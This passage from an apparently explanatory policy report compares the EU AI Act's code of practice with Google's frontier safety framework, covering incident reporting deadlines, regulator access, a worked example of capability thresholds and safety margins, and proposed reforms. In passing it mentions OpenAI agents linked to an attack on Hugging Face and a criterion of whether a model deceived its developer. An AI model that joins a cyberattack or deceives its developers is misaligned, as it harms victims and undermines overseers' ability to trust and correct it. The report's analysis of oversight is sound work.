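Measure 9.3 sets deadlines for an initial report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
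| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The provider must update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It must then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

These categories leave less room for argument than the American laws do. A company would probably have to treat an attack like the one on Hugging Face as a serious cybersecurity breach, without first deciding whether a model had deceived its developer or raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI linked its agents to that attack on 20 July 2026, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. Like other reporting deadlines, this one would not have helped OpenAI notice the attack sooner. Reporting to the AI Office also does not ensure that a victim outside the EU gets a warning.

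### Who can challenge the provider

Nobody outside Google can overrule its decision that a model is below a critical level. Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro with their own methods, and Google found their results consistent with its own. But Google chose the testers and made the final decision. In its framework, Google promises to involve external experts "as needed". If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments.

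Under Measure 1.4 of the EU code, a provider must give the EU's regulator, the AI Office, its complete framework, including the timeline estimates, within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office can then ask, for example, why a company expects to exceed a tier in 2029 when its test scores are doubling every few months. The AI Act also lets a scientific panel of independent experts alert the Commission to a model it suspects is dangerous.

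The act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since then it has been able to demand information and access to models, order a company to recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code is voluntary, so a company that dislikes its tiers and estimates can try to show in another way that it complies with the act.

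The public gets much less information. Measure 10.2 requires companies to publish only a summary of their framework, with sensitive commercial information removed if they choose, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. Google's public framework contains no estimate of when Google's models will reach any critical level. If Google has given such estimates to the AI Office, independent forecasters cannot compare them with their own or check later whether they were right.

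### One model under both arrangements

Suppose the invented company from earlier sections follows both Google's framework and the EU code. It needs nine months to build safeguards against cyberattacks. Its alert threshold is 6 of 12 hard challenges, and its critical level is the same as its next EU tier.

| Month | What happens | Google's framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The company estimates that it will reach the next tier in month 12 | Requires nothing | The estimate goes into the framework |
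| 5 | Training passes a preset amount of compute, and the model solves 4 challenges | Tests are optional | Lighter tests |
| 8 | The company is ready to release the model, which solves 8 challenges | Assess the distance to the critical level and write a response plan | Full assessment, and release only if the risk is acceptable with a safety margin |
| 12 | An improved version reaches the critical level | No general release without safeguards and a safety case | No release until the risk is acceptable |
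| 13 | The company learns that criminals used the month 8 version in a serious breach | Review the safety case or risk assessment if needed | Initial report within 5 days |

If the company starts work on the safeguards when the alert fires in month 8, they will be ready in month 17, and it will have to hold back the improved version for five months. If it starts in month 2, when it makes the estimate, they will be ready in month 11. Neither arrangement clearly requires it to start that early, but it might do so anyway, since five months without a new product would be very expensive.

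Holding back the release protects the public only from misuse by customers. The company can still use the improved version internally, and someone could steal it. Google's framework makes adequate security a condition for developing such a model further, but lets Google judge its security adequate if it matches that of other companies. The code is stricter on paper, because it requires the provider to judge the risk acceptable before continuing to develop or use the model.

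The company has the most freedom in month 8. If it adds a wide margin for later improvements, it may conclude that it cannot rule out the critical level, and both arrangements will require strong safeguards four months earlier. With a narrow margin, it can release the model with lighter safeguards. Under Google's framework, it could also decide that the critical level is still distant and raise the alert threshold to 9.

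### Hard scores and soft margins

A test score is harder to dispute than an opinion. Anyone with the same challenges can check whether a model solves 11 of them, and a company that wants to ignore the result has to explain it. A forecasting error like the one over the virology test would not have stopped an early-warning test from giving a warning. Tests also gave Google a reason to speed up work on safeguards in 2025, when nobody could show that its models had become dangerous. The EU's trigger points apply the same idea to models in training, whose capabilities outsiders can only guess at.

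The response to a score depends on the threshold, the margin and the safeguards, and in both arrangements the provider is the first to choose them. It benefits from a high threshold and a narrow margin, for the same reasons that put Anthropic's staff under pressure. Without breaking any rule, a provider can achieve as much by raising the threshold from 6 to 9 challenges as by secretly weakening its model.

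Companies have little reason to distort the timeline estimates, because the estimates trigger so little. A provider can still protect itself by giving a range so wide, such as 3 to 36 months, that it can hardly be wrong. Relying on outside forecasts might make an estimate worse, since these have tended to give dates that were too late and a provider can see its own unreleased models.

The AI Office could make more use of these estimates without letting them trigger a pause. It could record the dates each provider predicts, compare them with what happened, and ask for wider safety margins from companies that reach tiers earlier than they predicted. It could also require a provider to start building safeguards once the time left before its predicted date is shorter than the time needed to build them. That rule would give companies a reason to predict later dates, but a company that repeatedly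 did so would build up a record of missed predictions with the AI Office.

Thresholds need a different remedy. Before training a model, providers could publish the score that would trigger an alert and the score on the next, harder test that would count as reaching the critical level. They could still change a threshold when the science improves, as long as they reported the next model's results under both the old and new thresholds. The test questions should stay secret, but publishing the thresholds would reveal very little about them.
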